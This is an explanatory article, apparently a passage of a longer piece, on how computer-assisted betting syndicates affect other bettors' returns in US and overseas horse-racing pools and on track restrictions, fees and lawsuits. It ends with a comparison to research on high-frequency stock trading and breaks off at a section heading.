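Syndicates seem to have reduced the bias over time. In the 1980s, a bet at 1-1 returned about 50 cents more per dollar than a bet at 50-1. The gap has since fallen to 35 cents. The paper attributes the change to rebates, which made it worthwhile to bet more against the public's mistakes.

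### What is left for everyone else

When syndicates lose a smaller share of their bets than the takeout, other bettors lose a larger share on average. In a $100 pool with a 20% takeout, $80 goes back to bettors. If syndicates bet $20 and collect 90 cents on the dollar before rebates, they get $18. That leaves $62 for the people who bet the other $80. They get back 77.5 cents on the dollar, so their effective takeout, the share of their stakes they lose, is 22.5%.

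In general,

other bettors' return = ((1 − t) − s × r) / (1 − s)

where t is the takeout, s is the syndicates' share of the pool, and r is what they get back per dollar before rebates. If syndicates did no better than average, r would equal 1 − t and nobody else would lose anything extra. The extra loss grows with both their edge and their share. Rebates do not appear in the formula because the money comes out of the takeout, but they affect the result by encouraging syndicates to bet more.

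Scott Daruty of Elite Turf Club gave BloodHorse the same 22.5% example, and industry data support it. The Thoroughbred Racing Protective Bureau, an investigative body owned by racetracks, examined North American betting in March 2016. According to Equibase's *CRW Players Negatively Impacting Payouts*, which uses an older name for these bettors, they placed 15.9% to 20.2% of all bets by value and collected 17.9% to 23.1% of all winnings.

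The bureau's figures imply that syndicates got back about 90 to 92 cents per dollar bet before rebates, consistent with the returns described in the previous section. The article's conclusion that they did better than break even does not account for the takeout. With a 20% takeout, total winnings are only 80% of total bets, so a group that places 15.9% of the bets would need 19.9% of the winnings to break even.

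| Case | Takeout | Syndicates' share | Syndicates' return before rebates | Others' effective takeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daruty's example | 20% | 20% | 90% | 22.5% |
| Bureau, lower figures | 20% (assumed) | 15.9% | 90.1% | 21.9% |
| Bureau, upper figures | 20% (assumed) | 20.2% | 91.5% | 22.9% |
| Illustration of a complicated bet | 24% | 35% | 92% | 32.6% |
| Same bet, less successful syndicates | 24% | 35% | 83% | 27.8% |

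The last two rows are hypothetical examples that use the New York superfecta takeout of 24% and a syndicate share of 35%, which is near the top of the estimates for such bets. With the 17% rebate that syndicates often get on superfectas, a return of 83% would only break even, while 92% would be very profitable. No published data show the true return, or even whether it falls between these two figures.

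These differences matter to someone who bets regularly. At a 20% loss rate, a person who starts with $100 and keeps betting whatever comes back can expect to bet $500 in total before the money runs out. At 22.5% the total is $444, and at 32.6% it is $307. The track also benefits from this repeated betting because it takes a cut of each bet.

### Would other skilled players take the syndicates' place?

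Daruty offered BloodHorse a test of the theory using customers of XpressBet, the Stronach Group's retail platform. Their combined win rate (the amount they collected divided by the amount they bet) fell by 1.6% over ten years. He considers this consistent with the predicted 2.5-point loss, which he reduces slightly because some CAW players were already active in 2016.

The bureau's figures suggest that the reduction should not be slight. Syndicates already placed 16% to 20% of bets in March 2016, close to their current 22.9% share at Santa Anita, so the 1.6% fall can reflect only the growth in their effect since then, not what they were already taking. It may also have other causes, such as customers moving to bets with a higher takeout. The company has not published the underlying data, and a platform-wide average mixes casual customers with skilled ones who receive rebates.

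Casual bettors seem to do much worse than this average. BloodHorse's interviewer cited effective takeouts of over 28% for people betting at the track during a September meeting at Churchill Downs, and over 32% at Kentucky Downs. Daruty replied that racegoers who bet at the windows tend to be occasional visitors and are the least sophisticated part of the market. This is a fair objection to blaming syndicates for the whole loss, because people who pick badly or choose expensive bets would lose heavily in any pool.

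A similar problem affects the Thoroughbred Idea Foundation's evidence from days when Gulfstream Park in Florida pays out a jackpot built up over earlier races. With the jackpot added, bettors as a group should lose less than usual. But in the foundation's sample from 2015 to 2021, customers of four large retail platforms lost well over the usual 20% to 21%, while syndicates often did very well. The foundation chose which days to show, and large jackpots attract unusually many syndicates.

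Daruty's main defence is that removing syndicates would not help the average customer. He compares the pool to a poker table where, if you are a weak player and the best player leaves, you will "just lose your money over time to the new best player". Skilled bettors existed before the syndicates, as the Atlantic City study found, but the formula's extra 2.5 points are measured against a pool in which nobody has an edge, so they probably overstate what other bettors lose to syndicates.

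But the argument holds fully only if the bettors who replace the syndicates are as skilled and bet as much. If skilled individuals took over with 15% of the pool and a return of 85 cents on the dollar, the other bettors' effective takeout would be 20.9% rather than 22.5%. They would still lose money to more skilled bettors, but most of the extra loss would disappear. Human players get smaller rebates and can't price thousands of combinations in seconds, so they seem unlikely to match the syndicates in complicated bets. Daruty's argument is stronger for win pools, where software has less of an advantage.

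### How much of the late money is theirs?

Estimates of these losses depend on the syndicates' share of each pool, which tracks rarely publish. *Gramm-McKinney Study Shows Late CAW Activity in NY Pools is Growing* estimates this share indirectly at Aqueduct, a New York track. The operator allows CAW in the Early Pick 5, a bet on the winners of the first five races, but bars it from the Late Pick 5, on the last five. Both have a 15% takeout and a 50-cent minimum. The study measured how much of each pool arrived in the final betting cycle, just before the pool closed, during four winter seasons.

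| Pool | CAW access | Bet in final cycle, 2022 | Bet in final cycle, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Pick 5 | Allowed | 8.4% | 28.8% |
| Late Pick 5 | Barred | 2.2% | 9.4% |
| Win | Restricted | 11.0% | 16.8% |
| Exacta (first two in order) | Allowed | 17.5% | 44.3% |
| Trifecta (first three in order) | Allowed | 20.9% | 47.6% |

The gap between the two Pick 5 pools grew from 6.2 percentage points in 2022 to 23.0 in 2024, then fell to 19.4 in 2025. If ordinary bettors behave alike in both pools, the gap approximates the syndicates' share of the Early Pick 5. Gramm and McKinney also estimated that syndicates now supply at least 30% to 35% of the trifecta and superfecta pools, up from around 10% three years earlier. They call this estimate less definitive because it compares different kinds of bet.

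Late betting is only a proxy for syndicate betting, as they acknowledge. Some late money comes from other people, and some syndicate money arrives earlier. The Late Pick 5 figures show that people outside the CAW platforms are betting later too. The comparison also can't distinguish syndicates betting more from syndicates placing the same bets later, so the apparent tripling of their share since 2022 is less certain than its current level.

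The Aqueduct figures imply that syndicates bet about two-thirds of the final-cycle money in the Early Pick 5. That is far more than the 30% CAW share Daruty reported for the last minute at Santa Anita, but the two figures may be consistent. His average covers the full minute, while syndicates concentrate their bets in the last few seconds, and Santa Anita's high host fee keeps much of their money out of the win pool.

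Both sources have an interest in the answer. Gramm bets professionally against the syndicates, and the study ends by calling for tighter limits on them. Daruty runs a platform that earns money from their bets. The Thoroughbred Idea Foundation analysed records from California's racing regulator, which provide a better check because they identify CAW accounts directly. In 2022 the 17 largest accounts supplied about 14% of the win pool at Del Mar, but more than 32% of the trifecta and superfecta pools and 38% of the pick five. Those shares make the estimates for New York's complicated bets look reasonable.

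The same records show that between 2018 and 2022, after adjusting for inflation and the number of races, betting by everyone outside the main CAW platforms fell in nine of Del Mar's 11 types of pool. Syndicate betting rose by at least 23% in nine of the 11. The timing fits the complaint that syndicates drive people away, but the US Supreme Court also let states legalise sports betting in 2018, which gave gamblers an alternative. And other bettors' spending grew most in the pick six, where the effective takeout was over 46%. Poor returns evidently did not put them off that bet, although the jackpot and a new 20-cent minimum may have made the high takeout easier to overlook.

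## What happened when racing operators restricted or repriced the syndicates?

Syndicates have bet less wherever an operator cut them off early or charged them more. In New York, late odds changes also became much smaller, and other people bet more over the following summer. The operators have published how much each group bets but not how much it wins, so it is harder to tell whether those other people now lose less.

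### New York's early cut-offs

The New York Racing Association (NYRA) was the first US operator to restrict when computer-assisted wagering (CAW) players could bet. In July 2021 it barred them from win pools once the countdown reached two minutes to post, the scheduled start of the race. In February 2026 it added a limit at one minute to post for nearly all its other pools. BloodHorse's *NYRA Seeing Reduced Volatility in Late Odds Changes* (2026) explains that the countdown changes from two to one with 1 minute 59 seconds left, and that the horses then take some time to load into the gate. Ordinary bettors therefore get about three minutes after the one-minute deadline.

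NYRA's announcement, McKenna's *NYRA to implement new guardrails for CAW activity* (2026), requires CAW activity to "cease" at that point. But tracks define CAW by speed, so a syndicate can keep betting if it slows to six bets a second, and so can a retail customer's AI agent. Most professional programs can send hundreds a second, according to Daily Racing Form (2026), so the limit restricts them, especially in pools with many possible combinations. At six bets a second, covering all 720 possible trifectas in a ten-horse race takes two minutes, while covering all 90 exactas takes 15 seconds.

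When NYRA's chief executive, David O'Rourke, outlined the plan in a discussion in December 2025, the moderator raised this objection and asked how he would stop syndicates from betting huge amounts on exactas within the limit. O'Rourke replied that tracks needed to update their odds faster and that he had asked for a way to measure volatility, according to BloodHorse's *NYRA to Throttle CAW in Most Pools Minute Before Post* (2025). Scott Daruty of Elite Turf Club agreed that large late bets would still get through, but did not think this would make the policy a failure.

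Most of the syndicates' money moved earlier. Jack Jeziorski, a NYRA executive, said in Daily Racing Form's *Price volatility down due to NYRA's CAW measures* (2026) that the remaining syndicates send the vast majority of their bets just before the cut-off. He said some then stop, but "quite a number" continue at six bets a second.

NYRA measures the effect with an index it developed with the Thoroughbred Racing Protective Bureau. The index is the average deviation in odds changes across all the horses in a race, so zero would mean no change. For exactas, it averaged 5.95 in January and 2.59 from 11 February, when the rule took effect, to 25 May, a fall of 56%.

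The rule is probably the main cause of the fall. O'Rourke said in Thoroughbred Daily News' *With Guardrails In Place, CAW Play At NYRA Has Fallen* (2026) that the fall appeared within the first few weeks and then held steady, whereas seasonal changes are gradual. Seasonal changes may still have contributed, because pools and fields change between January and May and the same bet moves a small pool more than a large one. NYRA also judged its own policy by a measure it helped design, used a single winter month as the baseline and gave no figures for another track over the same period.

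The index could fall because syndicates place the same bets two minutes earlier, which puts their information on the screen while other people can still use it. It could also fall because syndicates bet less, in which case some of their information may never reach the odds, and the final odds may be less accurate. Both seem to have happened in New York. The index can't separate the two effects because it measures how far the odds move, not how close the final odds are to the horses' true chances.

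### Did other people bet more?

The betting totals changed a good deal between spring and summer.

| Period in 2026, compared with 2025 | CAW betting | Other betting | Total | CAW share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 February to late May | −48.4% | −2.6% | −8% to −10% | From 20–22% to 12–13% |
| Belmont Stakes festival, five days in June | −44.7% | +12.7% | +1% | From 20% to 11% |
| Saratoga, July to September | −24.2% | +10.2% | +3.5% | From 19.5% to 14.3% |

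*CAW handle drops nearly 50% at NYRA amid new rules* (Horse Racing Nation, 2026) provides the spring figures for the two groups, and O'Rourke provides the range for the total. The CAW shares in that row compare the period with the months before the rule. Horse Racing Nation reports that the total fell only 3.4%, but losing nearly half of the CAW money would by itself reduce the total by about 10%.

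In the spring, other people did not replace the syndicates' money. Their own betting fell, though by slightly less than the US market's 3.4%. Total betting fell by 23.9% in the first quarter, but Daily Racing Form attributes only five percentage points of that to syndicates. NYRA had also cancelled nine days of racing because of the weather and rescheduled many of them from weekends to weekdays.

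NYRA officials said two of about 20 CAW players accounted for nearly all the decline in syndicate betting. Daily Racing Form reports that both left the pools entirely, while Thoroughbred Daily News quotes O'Rourke as saying no team left "altogether". Either way, a decline that came almost entirely from two customers is a poor guide to how a typical syndicate would respond elsewhere.

Other betting first rose at the Belmont Stakes festival, by more than the $17.9 million drop in CAW betting (Angst 2026, *Dollars & Sense*). The same rule had applied in May, when other betting was slightly down, so the rule alone can't explain the sudden change. The festival is a short, popular event with a large crowd.

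Saratoga was a longer test, with 45 days of racing and $905 million in bets. According to Daily Racing Form's *Saratoga 2026* (2026), syndicates bet $41.3 million less than in the previous summer, while other people bet about $72 million more. But the weather was mostly good, and NYRA ran 206 races on turf, up from 176 the year before. Turf races averaged 1.33 more runners than dirt races, and larger fields usually attract more betting.

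The extra turf races explain little of the rise in other betting through field size alone. Thirty more of them would raise the average field across the meet's 464 races by less than 0.1 runners, or about 1%. Good weather may have mattered more, since it brings people to the track. But syndicates bet a quarter less with the same weather and races, so the rule is a convincing explanation for their drop. There is no similar comparison to show whether the rule also caused the rise in other betting.

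Del Mar, whose summer meet overlapped with Saratoga's, offers a partial comparison. Daily Racing Form's *Del Mar shows handle gains during 2026 summer meet* (2026) reports that average daily betting on its races rose by 0.2%, with slightly smaller fields. Saratoga's daily average rose by 1.2%, so overall betting there grew only slightly more than at a track without the new rule. The Del Mar figures do not separate syndicates from the public, so they cannot show whether the public bet more there too. Del Mar had also introduced its own win-pool cut-off about a quarter of the way through its 2025 meet, which weakens the comparison.

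Some of the growth in other betting could also come from relabeling, because software that places no more than six bets a second may count as retail.

### How much could the public have gained?

The formula in the previous section gives a rough estimate of how much the change saved other bettors. Suppose the takeout at Saratoga averages 20% and syndicates get back 90 cents on the dollar before rebates. When the syndicates' share of the pools falls from 19.5% to 14.3%, other bettors' effective takeout falls from about 22.4% to 21.7%. They save roughly three-quarters of a cent per dollar bet, or about $6 million over the meet.

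The saving would be larger if betting early also made the syndicates less accurate, and smaller if the two players who cut back were the weaker ones, because the remaining syndicate bettors would then win more per dollar bet.

On these figures, people who rebet everything they collected could bet about 3.5% more from the same starting money. Actual betting rose by 10.2%, so at least two-thirds of the increase must have come from something else. Some people may have come back because they trusted the odds more, as NYRA hoped, but the meet's results would look the same if they had come for another reason, such as good weather.

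Even so, NYRA probably earned more from the summer. Angst notes that a dollar from a retail customer usually brings a track more revenue than one from a syndicate, because syndicates get the largest rebates. In the spring, when nobody replaced the syndicates' money, O'Rourke described the lost revenue as a "headwind" but not a threat to NYRA's existence. NYRA owns 20% of Elite, so it may have lost money there as well.

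Other tracks might get different results. O'Rourke said that syndicates unhappy with the rule had "lots of places to play". If two of them took their money to other states, the people betting there may have lost more. A syndicate would have less reason to leave if every track had the same cut-off. O'Rourke told BloodHorse in July that "somebody had to be the test case", and Jeziorski said that other operators have begun to ask NYRA about its experience.

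NYRA is also trying to narrow the gap by giving the public more data. It has commissioned tools that let customers study past betting in the pools, with live data to follow. The tools will mostly help people with the skill or software to use them.

### Late odds changes with hardly any syndicate money

Gramm compared win pools across several tracks and found that large late changes in odds were much less common where operators had imposed a two-minute cut-off. NYRA, Del Mar and Santa Anita had done so by the end of 2025, while Churchill Downs, Keeneland and Gulfstream Park had not. The tracks also differ in other ways, such as pool size, but the pattern is what one would expect if syndicates cause many of the large changes.

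Del Mar introduced its rule on 31 July 2025, after complaints about the first seven days of its summer meet. In the most striking case, the odds on a winner called Nanci Griffith fell from 18-1 to 6-1 in the final update. BloodHorse's *Del Mar to Close Win Pool to CAW* (2025) also gives Gramm's count for the meet up to then, in which the odds fell late on 40 winners and rose late on 30. Late money therefore favoured the winner more often than not, but it raised the payout on nearly as many winners as it lowered, though people are more likely to remember the losses. The rule did not cover exactas and other complicated bets, which syndicates prefer.

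Syndicates almost disappeared from the win pool at Santa Anita's autumn meet that year, after the state's racehorse owners had demanded a two-minute cut-off. CAW betting on winners fell from $2.64 million in the autumn of 2024 to less than $75,000. Even so, Daruty told BloodHorse that in 15% of races the winner's odds fell by 10% or more in the last 30 seconds before betting closed.

This result proves that other people's money can move the odds late. It does not show that the cut-off failed, because Daruty gave no figure for the year before. A 10% fall is also modest, since it would reduce a $6.00 payout to $5.40, whereas Nanci Griffith's backers lost almost two-thirds of theirs. So the cut-off could have prevented most of the extreme changes and left many small ones.

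Ordinary customers are also betting later, now that they bet by phone instead of queuing at a window. Winfried Engelbrecht-Bresges, the chief executive of the Hong Kong Jockey Club, says in TTR AusNZ's *Hong Kong's $9 billion investment to target illegal betting* (2026) that 90% of the club's normal customers "bet later and later". The share of Aqueduct's win pool that was bet late also grew between 2022 and 2025, although NYRA's two-minute rule applied throughout.

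Daruty estimated that Santa Anita's cut-off cost about $750,000 in host fees over 16 days of racing, based on a fall of nearly $8.5 million in CAW betting across all the track's pools. Only about $2.6 million of that fall was in the win pool, where the 11.75% fee would have brought in about $300,000, and the rest was in pools that the rule did not restrict. Some syndicates may have bet less on the whole card because they could no longer bet late in the win pool. But Santa Anita had also raised its fees for CAW players in December 2024, between the two meets that Daruty compared, which could explain part of the loss.

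### Charging syndicates more

An operator that raises its fee can reduce the syndicates' betting and still earn money from them. The Hong Kong Jockey Club has raised its fee in steps. Its executive Michael Fitzsimons told Thoroughbred Daily News that in the 2023/24 season, betting by professionals fell by about 8% while the club's income from them rose by 2%. These figures imply that the average fee rose by about 11%. Some of the fall in betting may have had other causes.

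The club charges the most where software has the greatest advantage. For the Triple Trio, a bet with a very large number of combinations, it keeps 19% out of a 25% takeout. Fitzsimons said this leaves professionals with a rebate of 2% or 3% at most, or none. Professionals supply about 13% of the money across the club's pools, compared with 20% or more at many US tracks. Hong Kong therefore lets them bet until about 15 seconds before the scheduled start, much later than New York.

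Few tracks have Hong Kong's bargaining power. Syndicates need large pools, and Hong Kong's customers bet the equivalent of $17.3 billion on its races that season. A smaller track that raises its fee may lose more business. One example is Elite 2, a customer of Elite that bet at Del Mar. It reportedly had favourable terms there in 2021 but by 2023 had turned down a similar deal, which required a seven-figure payment in advance. Its betting at the track fell by more than $32 million between those years, according to Thoroughbred Daily News' *Update on CAW in California*. The worse terms may not explain the whole fall, since a syndicate that already planned to bet less would have had reason to decline the deal.

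Santa Anita's December 2024 fee increase applied equally to all CAW players. In the first quarter of 2025, these players bet 1% less than in the earlier season the racehorse owners used for comparison, while other people bet about 16% more. Gramm and Bill Nader, who leads the owners' group, took this as a sign of success. Nader estimated that the higher fees would add about $1 million a year to prize money.

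But Santa Anita also ran 67 more races, an increase of nearly 18%. Per race, other people's betting fell by about 2% and CAW betting fell by about 16%. The extra races were weaker attractions, which would tend to lower average betting per race, but the average field was nearly 8% larger than the year before, which should have raised it. The figures support the claim that higher fees discourage syndicates, because both groups could bet on the same races and responded differently. They are weak evidence that the public bets more as a result.

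Daruty accepted that the rise was "the exact right move" for a track that wanted to reduce the syndicates' share. But he thought it was the wrong way to make money, because better racing would have increased both groups' betting anyway.

Fees and cut-offs also address different complaints. A higher fee reduces the syndicates' price advantage but still lets them bet at the last second, while a cut-off prevents last-second bets without changing their rebates. Engelbrecht-Bresges favours combining the two by charging a higher takeout on bets placed in the closing seconds. He said that a price, unlike a block, gives people a reason to change their behaviour. If a syndicate earns five cents on each dollar, an extra charge of five cents would remove its entire profit from a late bet. Ordinary customers who bet late would also pay the charge, unless it applied only to professionals. He presented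 this as an idea that the right technology would allow, and offered no results.

### Pools without syndicates

NYRA bars syndicates from a few bets, including the Late Pick 5 and the Pick 6. The Aqueduct comparison in the previous section measured how late money arrives in the Late Pick 5, but not how much people win. The ban also doesn't keep out every skilled player, because someone with good software can still bet through a retail account.

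The French operator PMU went further in August 2024, when it barred large international bettors from the Quinté+, one of its best-known bets. PMU's head, Emmanuelle Malecaze-Doublet, predicted that payouts would rise sharply. She also said that one customer who won €1 million would have won €2 million without the international players.

These projections were made before the change, and they look too high to be typical. When an operator removes a group of bettors, their losing stakes leave the pool along with their winning tickets. Suppose the international players supplied 20% of the money. Removing them would double the payout only if they had held 60% of the winning tickets. With the bet's takeout of 37.85%, they would then have collected about €1.86 per euro bet. A syndicate might do that well in one race, but hardly on average. If it collected 95 cents per euro, its removal would raise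 other people's payouts by about 15%.

PMU also had a less drastic rule. According to unnamed sources cited by Thoroughbred Daily News, large international players who got back more than they bet had to return the excess to PMU, so they could profit only from rebates. Such a rule limits what syndicates take from the pool while still letting them correct the odds, but it also removes much of their reason to search for better information.

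### Bills and a lawsuit in the United States

Matt Lehman, a Democratic state representative in Kentucky, tried to abolish the syndicates' advantages by law. According to BloodHorse, he filed House Bill 39 after he backed a longshot at Keeneland and saw late CAW bets reduce his payout. The bill, *An Act relating to pari-mutuel wagering* (2026), would have opened pools to everyone on equitable terms and prohibited "preferential pricing, rebates, access, information, technology, latency, or other advantages" unless they were uniformly available to everyone placing the same type of bet in the same pool.

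Read literally, the clause might also have prevented Kentucky tracks from copying New York, because a pool reserved for retail customers and a later deadline for the public both give one class of bettor preferential access. A limit of six bets a second for everyone would be easier to defend. The clause is less clear about rebates. A track could argue that a rebate for anyone who bets $10 million a year is uniformly available, although hardly anyone could earn it. The bill went to a House committee on 14 January 2026 and died there, according to LegiScan's *KY HB39* (2026).

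Kentucky legalised fixed-odds betting on horses in the same session. The House gave House Bill 904 final approval by 64 votes to 19, according to Thoroughbred Daily News' *Kentucky Legislature Approves Anti-Stallion Cap, Fixed-Odds Bill*. The governor vetoed the bill, and the legislature overrode the veto on 14 April, according to Hello Rookie's *Kentucky Fixed-Odds Horse Racing Is One Step Closer* (2026). With fixed odds, someone who bets $100 at 5-1 collects $600 if the horse wins, even if the odds later change.

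Anyone who chooses such a bet avoids late odds changes. But the risk of facing a better-informed bettor moves from the other customers to the bookmaker, who will want to avoid it. Engelbrecht-Bresges gives this as a reason for keeping fixed odds out of Hong Kong racing. Some customers would always win, he said, "and then do you limit their bets? Do you exclude them?" A pool operator has less reason to limit or exclude winners, because it takes its cut whoever wins.

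The other legal challenge is the racketeering suit in federal court in New York. Ryan Dickey, who had bet about $100 a week, filed it as the only plaintiff in October 2025. His complaint alleged that CAW had transferred "billions to a small group of bettors", Daily Racing Form reported. The *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed in February, raised the number of plaintiffs to seven. It also added ten claims under state consumer-protection laws, according to Past the Wire's *The Right Grievance. The Wrong Lawsuit* (2026), an opinion piece by the handicapper Jonathan Stettin.

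The defendants replied in April that odds in a pool "change with every new wager" and that a late change is therefore not evidence of fraud. Churchill Downs added that customers of its TwinSpires site had agreed not to bring class actions. Someone who has lost a few cents on each dollar would spend far more on an individual lawsuit than they could recover.

Stettin expects the case to fail and thinks the plaintiffs attacked the wrong thing. He would have them argue that tracks publish one price and privately charge their largest customers another. He estimates that a large syndicate might effectively pay 11% to 13% after rebates in a pool with a published takeout of 17%. The plaintiffs would not have to trace any particular change in the odds to make this claim, but they would still have to show that the public did not know about the rebates and would have acted differently if it had known.

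In September 2026 the defendants argued that the bettors cannot identify a financial loss, Conneller reported. This argument has some merit. Syndicates increase other people's losses on average, but they also raise the payout on every horse they do not back, so some individuals may have come out ahead. To calculate one person's loss, an expert would need to compare that person's bets with the syndicates' bets in the same pools.

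The tracks and tote companies hold those records. Dickey's lawyers argued that archived betting data would prove the harm, while the defendants objected to the cost of producing it and the risk to trade secrets. In the latest reported ruling, on 20 February 2026, Judge Joan Azrack halted all evidence-gathering until further notice without giving reasons, according to Thoroughbred Daily News' *Judge Halts Process of Evidence-Gathering In Wide-Ranging CAW Lawsuit*. If she dismisses the suit before lifting that order, the plaintiffs will not get the records that could show what they lost.

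## Does high-frequency trading help or harm slower traders?

Studies of stock exchange trading records find that high-frequency trading both helps and harms slower traders. Automated market makers have made trading cheaper for most people. But a few of the fastest firms profit by racing to trade at outdated prices, which costs nearly everyone else a small amount, roughly 50 pence on a £10,000 share purchase. Large funds appear to lose more when fast firms detect their orders.

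### Posting offers and taking them

Market makers earn the spread on the offers they leave standing. In latency arbitrage, which traders call sniping, a firm takes somebody else's standing offer after news has made its price outdated but before the owner can change it. Market makers need speed to cancel their outdated offers, and snipers need it to reach those offers first, so one firm can use the same equipment for both.

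Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, examined the six firms that won the most races to outdated offers on the London Stock Exchange. In these races, two firms took about £2 of shares for every £3 they supplied, while the other four took £5 for every £1. A study that groups all six as "high-frequency trading" therefore averages two activities with opposite effects, taking offers and posting them. *Data-driven measures of high-frequency trading* (2024) measures the two separately, and predicts that more chances to trade against outdated offers will attract the firms that take offers and deter those that post them.

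### A race for an outdated offer

Suppose a dealer values a share at $10.00 and offers to buy at $9.98 and sell at $10.02. The price of a futures contract that tracks the stock market then jumps in Chicago, and everyone watching can work out that the share is now worth $10.10. The dealer sends a message to cancel the $10.02 offer, while three other firms, known as snipers, send orders to buy at that price. The exchange handles messages one at a time, in the order they arrive. If a sniper's order arrives before the cancellation, the sniper pays $10.02 for a share worth $10.10, and the dealer loses eight cents.

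This dealer has the same news as everyone else, unlike the dealer in Glosten and Milgrom's model. Budish, Cramton and Shim showed in 2015 that somebody will profit from such news even if every firm sees it at the same instant and has equally good technology, because a continuous exchange has to process one message before the others. This profit is hard to defend as payment for research, because the dealer was already correcting the price and the sniper makes it accurate only a tiny fraction of a second sooner.

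The dealer recovers the loss by charging everyone a wider spread. Aquilina and colleagues use a break-even condition that amounts to

investor trades × h = (public jumps + private jumps) × average loss per jump

where h is half the spread, which is what the dealer earns from each investor. A public jump is a change in value that everyone sees at once, and a private jump is one that only an informed trader knows about.

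Suppose that 80 investors an hour each trade one share with the dealer for reasons unrelated to news. The share's value also jumps by ten cents 20 times an hour, and four of those jumps are public. If h, half the spread, is two cents, the dealer earns $1.60 from the investors and loses eight cents on each jump, for a total loss of $1.60. Without the races to trade on the four public jumps, the dealer could break even with h at about 1.67 cents. The spread would fall from 4 cents to about 3.3, or by a sixth.

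A faster dealer would sometimes cancel its offers before they were sniped, but in the model it charges the same spread, because it has to earn as much from posting offers as it could from sniping other firms' offers.

Aldridge describes the contest over speed as a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm has to buy speed to avoid losing to the others, but when they all buy it, they all pay without gaining an advantage. Firms have spent money on microwave links, undersea cables and rooftop space near exchanges.

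### Cheaper trading and faster prices

The best early evidence that automation helps comes from the New York Stock Exchange. Until 2003, a human dealer called a specialist updated each stock's displayed prices by hand. The exchange then automated these updates for one group of stocks at a time. Trading programs got quicker feedback and sent more orders. *Does algorithmic trading improve liquidity* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2011) used the different start dates to separate the effect of automation from other changes in the market.

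In large stocks, spreads narrowed and adverse selection fell. Less of the new information in prices came from trades, presumably because programs changed their offers before anyone could take them. This is strong evidence of cause and effect, but it concerns algorithmic trading in general, years before firms raced over millionths of a second. *High-Frequency Trading around Large Institutional Orders* (van Kervel and Menkveld, 2017) reviews later studies that also link HFT itself to narrower spreads. However, Aquilina and colleagues note that most of the fall in trading costs came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. The much greater speeds since then have probably reduced costs by less.

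The main evidence on price efficiency comes from *High-Frequency Trading and Price Discovery* (Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan, 2014), which used Nasdaq data to separate lasting price changes from temporary pricing errors. High-frequency firms traded in the direction of the lasting changes and against the errors, even on the most volatile days. They did this with orders that accepted other traders' offers, while their own standing offers tended to lose to better-informed traders. The kind of order that improved prices is therefore also the kind that imposes adverse selection on others.

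The firms' trades predicted prices only seconds ahead. Harris objects that nobody decides within milliseconds where to invest capital, and his objection applies almost as well to seconds.

High-frequency firms account for 60% to 80% of price discovery, mainly through their standing offers, according to more recent research in an abstract published by Imperial College London. If firms mostly correct prices by changing their own offers, a market could lose many of its sniping trades and keep most of its price accuracy.

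### One race a minute in London

Budish, Cramton and Shim estimated that one well-known trade, between S&P 500 futures in Chicago and funds that track the same index, was worth about $75 million a year. It was hard to estimate a total for all such trades because ordinary exchange data record only successful orders. Without the failed orders, nobody can tell whether traders were racing to make the same trade.

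Aquilina and colleagues got around this with messages that the UK's financial regulator had used its legal powers to obtain from the London Stock Exchange. The data cover 43 trading days in autumn 2015 and include 2.2 billion messages about the 350 largest UK-listed companies. These include failed attempts to buy, sell or cancel. The researchers counted a race when at least two participants went for the same offer at almost the same time, at least one of them tried to take it, and some succeeded while others failed.

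The average stock in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. If the messages had arrived at random, two would have come as close together as they do in a race only one to four times a day. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). A stock's races lasted a total of 0.043 seconds a day but accounted for 22% of the value traded.

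Each race was worth only about £2 on average, and about a fifth of them lost money. The six leading firms won 82% of the races. They mostly took offers from slower firms, which supplied 58% of the shares traded in races. When someone took their offers in a race, the fast firms lost nearly as much money on average as the slower ones.

The races cost everyone else about £53,400 for each £1 billion traded outside them. On a £10,000 purchase, that is 53 pence of the roughly £3.17 that the buyer pays because of the spread. Aquilina and colleagues conclude that ending the races would cut the cost of the spread by 17%, close to the sixth in the example above. They calculated the 17% by combining their measurements with the model, and did not observe an exchange ending its races. The figure also depends on how close together messages must arrive to count as a race.

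| Longest gap that counts as a race | Races per FTSE 100 stock per day | Estimated fall in trading costs without races |
|---|---|---|
| 100 microseconds | 389 | 9.5% |
| Main estimate, about 200 microseconds on average | 537 | 17% |
| 500 microseconds | 720 | 28% |
| 3,000 microseconds | 800 | 42% |

A longer gap between messages includes slower firms that were also racing, but makes it harder to argue that every firm had the same news at the same time.

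The researchers estimate that the races are worth about £60 million a year in UK shares and $5 billion in shares worldwide, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. The worldwide figure is much less certain than the count of races because it assumes that other exchanges resemble London in 2015. It also excludes futures, options and currencies. Budish helped write the theory that the study tests, but the researchers do not exaggerate the effect on the public, and they say that ordinary households need not worry about the cost when saving for retirement.

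Newer measurements are scarce. Aldridge's 2026 survey and *Engineered Simultaneity* (2026), a paper on price differences between exchanges, still rely on the London results. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026), a study of trading data from the Chicago futures exchange CME, gives one reason: the exchange's public feed leaves out failed orders, so outsiders cannot repeat the London method there.

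### When rain slows the fastest firms

Weather provides a more direct test of how much a speed advantage harms slower traders. In 2011 and 2012, a small group of firms sent news between Chicago and New York over microwave networks, which were about 30% faster than the fibre-optic cable that others used. Heavy rain or snow anywhere along the route disrupted the microwaves and forced these firms back onto the cable. *Every Cloud Has a Silver Lining* (Shkilko and Sokolov, 2020) compares trading in New York during these periods with trading at other times.

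In bad weather, New York prices reacted to Chicago two milliseconds later, which is exactly how much slower cable is than microwave. Adverse selection fell by up to 6.7% and trading costs by up to 5.2%. Traders do not choose when it rains, so something else is unlikely to have caused both changes. In a 2016 draft, Shkilko and Sokolov also tested whether the cause was instead gloomy weather slowing down traders in the two cities. The result held when they used only rain and snow in Ohio, which every network crosses but where few financial firms are based.

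In the winter of 2012–13, one network operator began selling up-to-date prices to anyone who subscribed, and trading costs fell again. Bill Harts, who headed a lobby group for high-frequency firms, took this as evidence that wide access had restored the market's quality, "rain or shine". The study supports him on one point, that speed does less harm when more firms have it. But equal access doesn't end the races. In the London data, from almost three years later, six firms were still beating one another by a few microseconds and mostly taking offers from everyone else.

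### Following a large order

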